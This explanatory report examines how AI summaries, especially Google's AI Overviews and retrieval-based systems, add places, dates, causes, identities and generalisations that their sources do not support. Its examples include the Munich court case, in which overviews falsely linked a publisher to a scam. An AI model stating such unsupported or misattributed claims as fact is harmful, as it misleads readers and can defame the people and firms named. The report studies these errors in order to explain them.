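# Why AI summaries add false claims to accurate sources

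## What does it mean for a summary to say more than its sources?

An AI summary is a text that a language model writes from other texts, such as a contract or a set of web pages. The most widely read are AI Overviews, the answers Google shows above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts the audience of Google's search page at 2.5 billion people a month.

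A summary can be wrong even when every source page is right, because the model may add a place, a date or a cause that none of the pages contains. Researchers mostly call such additions "hallucination", a term that also covers much else. The narrower term "over-inference" means stating as fact something that neither appears in the source text nor follows from it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a Munich court held Google liable in May 2026 for an overview with assertions that appeared nowhere in the cited pages.

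### From question to answer

The simplest case is a summary of one document. A user pastes in an article, the model writes a shorter version, and anyone who doubts a sentence can check it against the article.

A search answer takes more steps. The system may turn one question into several searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch relevant pages from its index. A language model (for AI Overviews, a customised version of Google's Gemini) writes an answer from those pages, with links to pages that should support it. Fetching documents first and having a model write from them is generally called retrieval-augmented generation,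 or RAG. Google also calls it grounding.

Google wrote in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Overviews show only information supported by good web results, and so generally don't hallucinate in the way other language-model products might. Later in the same document, it conceded that the overviews may misinterpret web content or miss context.

Judging a search answer is harder than judging a summary of one document, partly because there are more sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews and found a median of eight cited pages per overview. These pages can disagree. One overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, but only one of two cited pages that dated the film gave that year, and the other gave 2023. The reader also sees only links, not the text the model worked from. According to Google's *AI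 features and your website*, the models keep finding supporting pages while they generate the response, so a link next to a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page.

Both kinds of summary also draw on parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training rather than from the supplied text. A model summarizing a document about London or golf has already seen a lot of text about the subject during training.

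### Faithful and factual

Faithfulness is whether a summary contains only what its source supports, while factuality is whether a statement is true of the world, regardless of the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) recommends distinguishing the two, and notes that some earlier work treated the source as the standard of fact, which makes them the same. As *FaithBench* (2024) points out, some researchers use "hallucination" for false text and others for text that departs from its input, so a "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which it counts.

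A statement can have either property without the other, but many have both. For example, one overview credited Ryan Coogler with his first Oscar, for best original screenplay, and a cited page had the same fact in nearly the same words.

A sentence that faithfully summarizes a false source is also false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on a personal website that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours, both ChatGPT and Google were repeating the result in faithful summaries of his page.

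*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, gives a good example of a sentence with neither property. One article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In a model's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor.

A summary can also add a claim that is true but unsupported by its source. *FaithBench* gives the example of a passage that describes water as having a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage. More often, the added claim doesn't contradict the source. Another model, summarising the Goldsmith article, called the contest the *2016* London mayoral election. The year is correct but doesn't appear in the article, though the BBC journalist's own summary included it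 too. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are fairly tolerant of it, since human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. But a reader who has only the article can't distinguish a correct addition from a wrong one, and in their study more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The study tested models from 2020 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

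Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well cited pages supported Google's AI overviews and how accurate the overviews were. They entered 3,611 health questions into Google and used a classifier to judge whether the cited pages backed each statement in the overviews. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written. The rank correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01, and it was the same for a combined score of accuracy and completeness.

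The result is only weak evidence that faithfulness and factuality are unconnected in practice. Of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors, so the "accuracy" score mostly measures what the answers left out. The classifier also disagreed with human coders on about one statement in five, and such noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The safer reading is that a high rate of supported statements was not a sign of a better medical answer.

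### Entailment, contradiction and the neutral case

So far this report has used the word "support" loosely. The usual way to make it precise is entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases, using *D* for the document, *s* for a sentence of the summary and ⊨ for "entails".

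- **Entailment**, *D* ⊨ *s*. The document supports the sentence.
- **Contradiction**, *D* ⊨ ¬*s*. If the document is true, the sentence must be false. In one article the boxer-turned-fighter's opponent, José Aldo, was due to make the eighth defence of his title against Conor McGregor, and a summary gave the eighth defence to McGregor.
- **Neutral**, neither of these. The document leaves the matter open.

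A source can entail a statement without containing its exact words. One article reported that the 2021 athletics world championships had been awarded without a bidding process, and mentioned that the 2007 event in Osaka had been too. A summary added that this was "not the first time". The article doesn't contain those words, but they follow from it, and Ding and colleagues count them as supported.

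Most of the difficulty lies in the neutral case, which Ding and colleagues divide using *E*, knowledge of the world outside the document. If the document and outside knowledge together entail the sentence, (*E* ∪ *D*) ⊨ *s*, they label it "Out-Dependent". Otherwise, they label it "Fabricated". In their example of an Out-Dependent sentence, the article says that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. That is true, and obvious to anyone who follows golf, but the article alone doesn't entail it. Out-Dependent sentences made up about 9% of the total, averaged across models. The scheme assumes that the document and outside knowledge never conflict, so it can't classify the smelly water or the hot-dog contest.

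Work on search-style answers uses much the same division. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, refuted and ungrounded, where an ungrounded claim may still be true. In practice, what counts as "supported" varies. Xu and colleagues label claims with inferred rather than literal support "Vague" and count them as consistent with the sources. One such claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave that end time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length of three and a half hours, which makes the claim a sensible guess but doesn't strictly entail it.

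A faithfulness error can be intrinsic, meaning that it contradicts or distorts the source, or extrinsic, meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses the same distinction to generate its examples, with one prompt for claims that contradict a passage and another for plausible claims that nobody could verify from the passage. Over-inference includes both kinds of error but is typically extrinsic.

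Not everyone uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" this way, which matters when comparing figures. Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic error misuses terms that are in the document, even if the document doesn't contradict the result, and an extrinsic error adds something new. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic errors as inconsistent with training data or reality. On that definition, the correct "2016" would not be an error.

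### A worked example

The following source and summary are invented.

> **Source:** The bakery firm, based in Leeds, opened a new plant in March. In April it cut 200 jobs.
>
> **Summary:** The firm opened a plant in Leeds in March, which led it to cut 200 jobs that month.

To assess the summary, one has to split it into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, because the summary as a whole can't usefully be called right or wrong. Xu and colleagues do this with a language model, which breaks up compound sentences, replaces pronouns with names and removes repeats. Here, this produces five claims.

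| Atomic claim | In the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The firm opened a plant in March. | The same | Supported |
| The plant is in Leeds. | Leeds is where the firm has its base; no location for the plant | Not stated (extrinsic) |
| The firm cut 200 jobs. | The same | Supported |
| The opening of the plant led to the cuts. | Two events in order, no cause | Not stated (extrinsic) |
| The cuts came in March. | April | Contradicted (intrinsic) |

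The source supports two claims out of five, or 40%.

The plant may well be in Leeds, since firms often build near where they are based, but the claim would still be unsupported. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, it would be an intrinsic error because "Leeds" appears in the source. Finding a contradiction also takes a little interpretation. A firm could cut 200 jobs in March and another 200 in April, so the summary contradicts the source only if both mean the same cuts, as any ordinary reader would assume.

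Every place, month and number in the summary comes from the source, so someone who checked only for that would find no mistakes. The mistakes are all relation errors, meaning that the summary wrongly links details that are each reported correctly.

The score of 40% depends on how the summary is split into claims. It would be zero if the whole summary counted as one claim, and two out of four if the splitter missed the claim about Leeds. When Xu and colleagues checked their splitter on 100 overviews, very few of its claims were wrong, but it had missed about one fact in six. A plain count also gives every claim the same weight, although the invented cause would probably bother the bakery much more than the wrong month.

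### Faults that resemble over-inference

When an AI summary repeats a false claim from its source, as with the hot dogs, the error is in choosing that source or accepting its claim. Comparing the answer with the page will never reveal this error, because the two agree.

Citing the wrong page is easier to confuse with over-inference. Suppose the claim that the bakery opened a plant in March carried a link to an article about some other company. Only the link would be wrong, but a reader who clicked it would find no mention of the plant, just as if the model had made it up. Germain mentions AI answers with links to pages that don't contain the information. Telling the two faults apart requires every page the model was given, and outsiders rarely have those. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised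 keeping the child awake. None of the cited pages gave that instruction. It could have come from an uncited page or from parametric knowledge, and nobody outside Google can tell which. Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by checking each claim against all the pages an overview cites, so a misplaced link within the answer doesn't count against the claim.

Leaving something out is the opposite fault. "The firm opened a plant in March" is a fully faithful summary of the bakery story, because its only claim is in the story, but it omits the loss of 200 jobs. A model could get a perfect faithfulness score by writing almost nothing, so Agnoli and colleagues also graded completeness. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the available completeness points.

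Xu and colleagues label a claim "Omitted" when no cited page addresses it. For example, one overview directed people to the ticket seller AXS for Coachella 2026, although none of its cited pages mentioned AXS. In the terms above, this is an extrinsic error, because the overview added the claim. When Xu and colleagues name omission as the dominant failure of AI Overviews, they mean that the information is missing from the sources, but someone who reads only their abstract could easily think it is missing from the overviews.

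## Which false relations do AI summaries add?

The invented bakery summary had a wrong month, an unsupported place and an unsupported cause. Real summaries contain these kinds of errors and two more. In an error of identity, the summary attaches facts about one party to another. In an error of scope, it presents something true of a few cases as true in general. The kinds overlap, and one sentence can contain several of them.

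### Place

One of the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked called Artemis II "a crewed mission that orbits the Moon". A page it cited explained that the spacecraft would not land on the Moon "or even go into lunar orbit", but would loop around it instead. A spacecraft in lunar orbit circles the Moon until it fires its engine to leave, while one on a flyby passes the Moon once and returns to Earth.

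The overview correctly said that the mission had a crew and went to the Moon, and got only the path wrong. The mistake is easy to make because, in everyday English, something that loops around the Moon more or less orbits it. The writer of the cited page apparently expected this confusion and explicitly ruled out an orbit, which makes the error intrinsic. Looking for matching words wouldn't catch it, because the page does contain "lunar orbit", just after a "not".

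### Time

The overview about the end of the 2026 Oscars used a time from another year. That was a sensible estimate, but the overview made a bigger addition by saying the ceremony was "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. ET". The word "scheduled" would make a reader think that the organisers had announced an end time for 2026, but none of the cited pages mentioned one.

Summaries can also reverse the order of two times. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives an example from a chat about a car journey. Jane wants to avoid stress, so she proposes meeting at 4:30 instead of 5. In a language model's summary, she suggests meeting later. Unlike the Oscars estimate, this can't be defended as a sensible guess, since 4:30 is earlier than 5.

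### Identity

The best-documented case of mistaken identity concerns a Munich publishing house with twelve brands and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. A subsidiary publishes books and magazines, mostly on technology and history, under the name GeraMond. In LG München I (2026), the Regional Court Munich I banned Google from repeating most of the claims about the two companies in two AI Overviews (judgment of 28 May 2026, file number 26 O 869/26).

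The first overview dates from 20 January 2026. The search combined the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested after the name. The overview began with "Yes". Its opening sentence described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices, especially in connection with subscription traps, and included two company names in brackets: Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH.

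Below that, the overview listed the scam's supposed features: customers took out paid subscriptions without realising it, paid digital content stayed locked, nobody answered written enquiries, and the firm used different names to make itself harder to trace. It ended with advice on disputing bills and a warning to be extremely careful.

A second overview, six days later, stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24. It added that people received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after supposed phone calls that many of them couldn't remember.

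Both overviews cited the same article first, a law firm's warning whose title begins "Beware of". The article never mentions either publisher. In the court's view, the claim about phone calls and packages evidently came from this article. If so, the model may have summarised it quite accurately and got only the subject wrong. The similar names might explain the mix-up, but the judgment doesn't cover how it happened.

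An identity error can produce many false claims at once, because a summary that treats two companies as one attributes facts about one to the other. A list of atomic claims would show a series of errors here, although several of them come from the single claim that Verlagshaus24 and Medienverlag 24 belong together. The citation doesn't help much, because a reader who clicked on it would find a similar billing trick and would have to notice that the article was about a different company.

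The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company, according to an English translation of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. So Google's system could distinguish the two at least some of the time.

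### Why the court held Google responsible

German law treats someone who makes a harmful statement differently from someone who only helps spread it. Vetrugno explains that courts have long put search engines in the second group, as "indirect interferers" who are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement. Google asked for that treatment, arguing that it merely displayed other people's information. The court refused and held Google directly liable as the maker of the statements.

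The court's main reason was over-inference, although the judgment doesn't use the term. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or claimed that they frequently changed names. These statements appeared only in the overviews, so the court attributed them to Google, which had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms. The court also considered that the overviews answered the query with a "Yes" and arranged their material under headings that none of the cited pages had.

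Google objected that users can see the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that an overview reads as a complete answer and that this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable, which left users little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link anyway.

Google also relied on rulings by Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, that search engines don't have to check pages in advance. Those rulings are based on the assumptions that people can't make sensible use of the web without search engines, and that a search engine can't reasonably investigate what strangers have written. The Munich court thought neither applied to AI overviews. Ordinary links already make the web usable, and Google can find an error like this one without any outside investigation,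 by comparing the overview with the pages underneath it. That comparison is a test of faithfulness, and even a fairly crude one should have shown that a source article never mentions the publisher.

The court was also concerned about who could be sued. If a claim appears in an overview but on none of its source pages, the people it harms have no case against the owners of those pages. If Google also had to act only on obvious violations, anyone harmed by a less obvious falsehood might have no remedy. The court did not decide whether Google should be liable only after a complaint, because Google had received one in this case.

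### What the publishers won and lost

The court dealt with the contested claims separately. The middle column gives its reasons in brief.

| Claim about the publishers | The court's reasoning | Who won |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices. | An opinion, but one that rests on a false connection | Publishers |
| They are connected with the other companies. | A factual claim; sworn evidence contradicts it | Publishers |
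| They lure customers into subscription traps. | An opinion without a factual basis | Publishers |
| They send bills after phone calls that never happened. | A factual claim, drawn from an article about someone else | Publishers (parent company only) |
| They demand money again after payment, change names to avoid being traced, withhold paid content and can't be reached. | Factual claims that Google failed to substantiate | Publishers |
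| They work with a debt collector. | A factual claim that the publishers failed to disprove | Google |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts by dubious means. | In neither overview | Google |

In some of these rows, "untrue" means only that Google didn't prove the claim. The publishers had a sworn statement as evidence against the supposed connection, which came from the Association of German Publishers and Booksellers, according to PPC Land. The court had no such evidence against the claims about locked content and unanswered enquiries. Because these claims damage a company's reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and it offered customer reviews. The court held that individual reviews by unknown users weren't enough, so it treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case. In this report's terms, it found them unsupported and did not establish whether they were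 false.

The publishers lost on the debt-collector claim. The court didn't consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement didn't address it.

The other defeat is harder to understand. The court found that neither overview contained the claim about selling subscriptions and collecting debts by dubious means, and that readers might at most infer it. But the first overview, reproduced in LG München I, ends by warning, in almost the same words, of a well-known scheme that does both. Strictly speaking, the subject of that sentence is the scheme, not the company. The court may have had this in mind, but the judgment doesn't discuss the sentence.

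Google has to pay 80% of the court fees and each publisher 10%. Google can also be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the ban. The ruling is an interim injunction, which a German court can grant on sworn statements without a full trial. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and there seems to be no decision on an appeal yet.

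Showing that the sources don't support a summary isn't always enough to win such a case. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview, but PPC Land reports that it dismissed the claim because the overview turned out not to be false.

### Cause and purpose

The first Munich overview also contains an invented motive. According to the overview, the firm operated under different names "to make attribution more difficult". This statement combines two atomic claims, that the firm uses several names and that it does so to hide.

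The claim about names may have some basis. Google told the court that customers in online forums had mentioned changes in the publisher's names and web addresses. The overview listed Verlagshaus, Verlagshaus24, GeraMont (its misspelling of GeraMond) and VGBahn. But a publishing house with twelve brands will naturally appear under several names, and the names alone don't show why it uses them. The alleged motive makes an ordinary business arrangement look like evidence of fraud. The court banned the sentence as a whole and did not rule separately on the motive.

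Causes and motives are easy to add because a single phrase is enough. Adding "to avoid being traced" to "The firm uses several names" turns it into an accusation. In the bakery story, "which led it to" turned two events into cause and effect.

But a source can support a causal claim without containing a word like "because". In a chat that Ferracane and colleagues use as an example, Greg tells Betsy he has to stay late at work and asks her to pick up Johnny. She answers "Again?", says she has to work long hours too, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary describes Greg's late work as "leading to a conflict". Neither of them mentions a conflict, but it is hard to read the exchange any other way.

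### Scope

When someone summarises "some customers complain that nobody answers their letters" as "the firm ignores letters", they drop "some", which limited the claim to certain customers, and "complain", which marked it as their account rather than an established fact. The shorter sentence can be false even if every complaint is genuine.

The Munich overviews contain several statements of this general form. The first overview claimed that the firm was hardly reachable by telephone and that written enquiries "are ignored", but didn't indicate how many customers had this experience. It also described the firm as "known for" dubious practices, which the court read as a claim that a fairly large group of people knew about them.

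To defend the overviews, Google submitted reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about unjustified reminders, poor customer service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Nobody outside Google knows whether the model used these posts. If it did, a faithful summary would have reported that some customers complained of such problems. People with a grievance may be more likely to write a review, so even a long list of complaints wouldn't show how the firm usually treats its customers.

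The claim about "subscription traps" goes even further. As the court observed, the reviews were about unsatisfactory service and the handling of orders, not about people who had subscribed without knowing it. The overview either made the complaint more serious and more general, or took it from a page about the other company.

### How researchers have classified these errors

Much of this typology predates AI Overviews and is covered by two error categories in FRANK, a 2021 collection of news summaries. A circumstance error gives the wrong setting for an event, such as its time or place. A discourse-link error joins statements wrongly, for example by putting events in the wrong order or making one the cause of another. FRANK's other categories are for wrong entities, wrong predicates (what happened, or what someone did), unclear or mistaken references such as pronouns, material from outside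 the article, and bad grammar.

In these terms, the wrong month for the bakery's job cuts is a circumstance error, the invented cause is a discourse-link error, and confusing two publishers is an entity error. Scope errors fit these categories less well, because "the firm ignores letters" may have the right entity and action and no particular time or place.

FRANK consists of English news articles and machine-written summaries, and people judged whether each summary sentence was faithful to its article. Researchers still use it to train and test faithfulness checkers, as in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025). But the summaries come from older models, so their mix of errors is weak evidence of the errors current models make.

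Ferracane and colleagues found that older error categories didn't suit newer models well. Many earlier schemes for dialogue sorted errors by part of speech. This works when a summary has the wrong noun or verb, but language models write longer and freer summaries, in which the error may be a whole inference. The team therefore introduced a category, "circumstantial inference", for statements that the conversation makes plausible but doesn't directly support.

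In its summary of the chat between Greg and Betsy, GPT-4 called Johnny "their son", which neither of them had said. In another chat, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game, and Cameron answers "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." A model's summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. That is plausible, but people also call their partners "honey".

Ferracane and colleagues explain the pattern with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Parents don't tell each other that Johnny is their son, so anyone who summarises their conversation has to leave the relationship open or guess it. The researchers think such guesses can be reasonable in everyday chat, but they consider it more serious to infer that a patient has diabetes because blood sugar came up in a conversation with a doctor.

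### How often each kind occurs

To count these errors, Ferracane and colleagues had GPT-4 and a smaller language model, Alpaca-13B, summarise dialogues from two collections, one of short written chats made up by linguists and one of natural spoken conversations. Two professional fact-checkers with linguistic training marked every passage that distorted the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. A linguist on the research team then sorted the errors into categories. For comparison, the team used summaries by BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically for the task. Annotators had already marked the errors in those summaries for earlier studies.

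| Share of each model's errors | GPT-4 and Alpaca | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inference | about 38% | 1% |
| Logical errors, such as events in the wrong order | about 17% | over 50% |

The rise in circumstantial inferences from 1% to 38% of all errors can't be due only to other errors becoming rarer. If the number of circumstantial inferences had stayed the same, the total number of errors would have had to fall to about a thirty-eighth of its previous level, and it didn't fall nearly that far. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, which was better than any of the older models, but Alpaca did worse than BART.

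Part of the difference may still come from the annotators. Different people marked the errors in the older summaries, and they may have accepted a plausible "their son" that the newer annotators would have marked. The fact-checkers in the new study also agreed only moderately on which passages were wrong, with an overlap score of about 67%. I trust the direction of the change more than the exact figures.

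The kinds of identity errors changed too. Ferracane and colleagues found that "referential" errors, which include mix-ups about who said or did what, were about equally common in summaries by BART and by the language models. In 95% of BART's referential errors, it was unclear what a noun or pronoun referred to. Of the language models' referential errors, 58% were misattributions, meaning that the summary credited a statement or fact to the wrong source. The Munich overviews contained a similar mistake involving companies.

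These percentages shouldn't be applied to current search answers, because GPT-4 and Alpaca date from 2023 and dialogue and web pages differ in how much they leave unsaid. The 2026 audit by Xu and colleagues covers current answers but sorts claims by how well the cited pages support them. Its "Incorrect" label would cover a wrong orbit, a wrong date and a wrong company, so its figures can't show which false relations are now most common.

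## Where between search and answer do the errors enter?

The mix-up in the Munich overviews could have come from Google's search fetching an article about the wrong company, the system passing on only a part of the article that didn't name the company, or the model confusing the two firms while writing. People outside Google can't tell which, because they see only the query, the answer and the links.

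In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical RAG system and asked it 3,108 English questions on subjects such as finance, law and medicine. The system cuts documents into passages ("chunks") and retrieves the ones that seem most similar to the question. Another model reranks these passages, and a language model writes an answer from the best of them. The team examined 377 wrong answers by hand and recorded the earliest stage where each went wrong.

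| Stage | Wrong answers that began there |
|---|---|
| Cutting documents into passages | 77 (20%) |
| Retrieving passages | 161 (43%) |
| Reranking them | 46 (12%) |
| Writing the answer | 93 (25%) |

Three quarters of the wrong answers began before the model started writing. But many of them weren't over-inference, since an answer also counted as wrong if it left out half of what the question asked for. A model given a bad passage can also reply that it can't answer instead of inventing something. Errors in the early stages can therefore lead to over-inference, but the over-inference itself happens while the model is writing.

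Google has described parts of its process, including the several searches it runs for one question and the effect of the question's wording. Its account leaves out how the system splits pages into passages, whether each passage keeps its page's date, and how the system distinguishes companies with similar names. Evidence about those steps comes mostly from research systems, so it is an inference that commercial products fail in the same way.

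### The question

A question can contain a claim. "Why does this firm cheat its customers?" presupposes that it does. The wording can then influence the answer both because the search favours pages that match it and because the model tries to answer the question as asked. Google acknowledges that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different answers, and each could be faithful to the pages it draws on. In the Munich case, the query contained the German word for "scam" and the overview began with "Yes".

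The premise can also come from an earlier question. AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, carries context from one question to the next. Google warns that this can happen even when the user meant the questions to be separate.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how often models go along with a false premise. They put each of about 13,000 true and false claims into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. They tested six models with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning helped only a little. Models using it still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% when the query was a demand.

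The study tested models from 2025 and describes no search step, so it can't show what a search product would do with the same queries. Fetched pages might refute or repeat the premise. The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported a false claim. About 12% involved outright fabrication, while in 43% the models had picked out supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented them. Models can select facts this way even when every page is accurate.

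Asking for a summary of a topic also implies that the documents cover it. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond when the documents don't, using 250 requests for a subtopic that none of the supplied documents discussed. They told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. Llama 3.1 70B, the most reliable of the five models, still wrote a summary for about 29% of the requests about news articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for about 79% of those about conversations.

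A model can also claim that something didn't happen when its sources just don't mention it. Someone asked Leung and colleagues' system how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing that month.

There is some evidence of this from commercial products too. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a report, on 25 difficult questions. Details such as dates had been altered so that no correct answer existed, and each agent had two attempts. Gemini's agent never reported that there was no answer. Grok's reported it for two questions, OpenAI's for seven, Perplexity's for eight and Qwen's for 18. But Qwen's agent also failed all 25 questions that had an answer, so it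 may just give up easily.

### What a passage loses

Writers don't repeat the date, place and subject in every sentence, because a reader of the whole page already knows them. A passage extracted from the page may include none of them. In the following invented example, the town of Port Ellery has lost its ferry.

> **Passage from a page titled "Port Ellery in 2019":** The Port Ellery ferry made its last crossing in October.
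>
> **Passage from a news article dated 2023:** Port Ellery's new harbour owner raised mooring fees in September.
>
> **Answer:** The Port Ellery ferry made its last crossing in October, after the harbour's new owner raised mooring fees.

Both passages are accurate, but the answer is false. The fees went up almost four years after the last crossing. The years were in the title of one page and the dateline of the other, and without them the two events seem to be a month apart. "After" also suggests that the fees drove the ferry out of business.

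Rewriting the passages before the model uses them could prevent this. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines this task as rewriting a sentence so that readers can understand it out of context, without changing its meaning. The first passage would become "The Port Ellery ferry made its last crossing in October 2019." *Get the gist?* (2023) explains that decontextualisation, unlike ordinary summarising, has to resolve pronouns and restore words that the writer left out.

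Names may need extra detail as well. *Molecular Facts* (2024) prompts a model to find a fact that separates a person from others with a similar name, such as a profession or birth date, and to add it to every claim about that person. But a model rewriting the text can also insert the wrong year or person, and the error would then look like part of the source. A simpler method is to put the page's title in front of each passage, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues did in their test system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In the example, the title would restore 2019 but not 2023.

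In the system that Leung and colleagues built, lost context often led to a missing answer. For example, a search about typhoons in the Philippines missed a passage explaining that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, because the passage didn't name the Philippines.

In other cases, the system replaced a missing answer with another detail from the documents. Asked which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium, it answered "The New York Stock Exchange." The documents didn't contain the answer, but some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. Asked for the year of a corporate report, the system gave years discussed in the report instead.

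To count such problems on a larger scale, the team used a language model to classify 832 wrong answers. It attributed 207 to passages that had lost their context. It found no such errors in a second collection, whose paragraphs people had chosen to be self-contained. After the team began cutting documents at sentence boundaries and gave the answering model more passages, the number in the first collection fell to 78. These counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the type of error only 40% of the time. Still, both comparisons suggest that how a system cuts up documents matters a lot.

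### Merging

A search for a name can return passages about different people who share it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave language models five passages and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football coach's death year.

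Wikipedia supports every fact in that biography, so checking one claim at a time gives it a perfect score. Chiang and Lee therefore also checked all the facts that seemed to be about one person against that person's page alone. On 100 biographies by Llama 2 13B, the share of supported facts fell from 94.8% to 78.4%. For ChatGPT it fell only from 98.3% to 92.1%, since ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each namesake. The passages came with page titles, some with labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the weaker models made many of these mistakes despite having information that distinguished the namesakes.

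These models are from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Companies interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) reported difficulty telling whether two entries were about the same entity or just had similar names. The Munich overviews look like another case. Overviews can also merge details from different years, as when one applied the end time of the 2025 Oscars to the 2026 ceremony.

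To merge sources safely, a model has to work out which statements are about the same thing and whether they agree. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested 14 open models on this, using pairs of news articles or peer reviews. The best model had an F1 score of 61% for finding statements that matched and 49% for finding statements that conflicted. F1 combines how many of the pairs a model finds with how many of its finds are right. Models did much better when given two sentences and asked only whether they matched or conflicted. So a model might easily recognize that 2019 and 2023 are different years, but never compare the two sentences that contain them.

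The largest of these models had 35 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the best commercial models can do.

### More documents, more errors?

Belem and colleagues tested whether errors increase with the number of sources. They used sets of two, three, four, five and ten news articles or conversations, with 500 sets of each size. Five models had to list what the documents contained about a given subtopic. Another language model then judged whether each bullet point matched any point the documents were known to contain.

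On average, up to 45% of the bullet points about news and 75% of those about conversations had no match. Belem and colleagues call these points hallucinated, but the models didn't necessarily make them up. When they checked more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were off topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. In the news summaries, only 0–9% of the errors were fabrications, and 9–37% misrepresented a detail, for example by turning one person's opinion into a general claim.

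Going from two documents to ten changed the error rate by at most about five percentage points for most models, and by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models did miss more of the relevant points with ten documents. But the documents never contradicted one another, so the experiment left out one of the main difficulties of real web pages.

When the models had to report only points that several documents shared, their error rates rose by about ten percentage points for news and four for conversations. In the summaries the researchers checked by hand, more than half of the errors were points that only one document had made. A check against the documents could easily miss this form of over-inference, because each point is in one of them and only the implication that the other document agrees is false.

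### Joining sentences

When a summary combines several sentences into one, the words that join them can add a claim the source doesn't make. In Chiang and Lee's example, Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are right, but the causal link is absurd. Real cases are harder to spot because the link is usually plausible.

"In" can do the same with places, as when the bakery summary put the new plant in Leeds.

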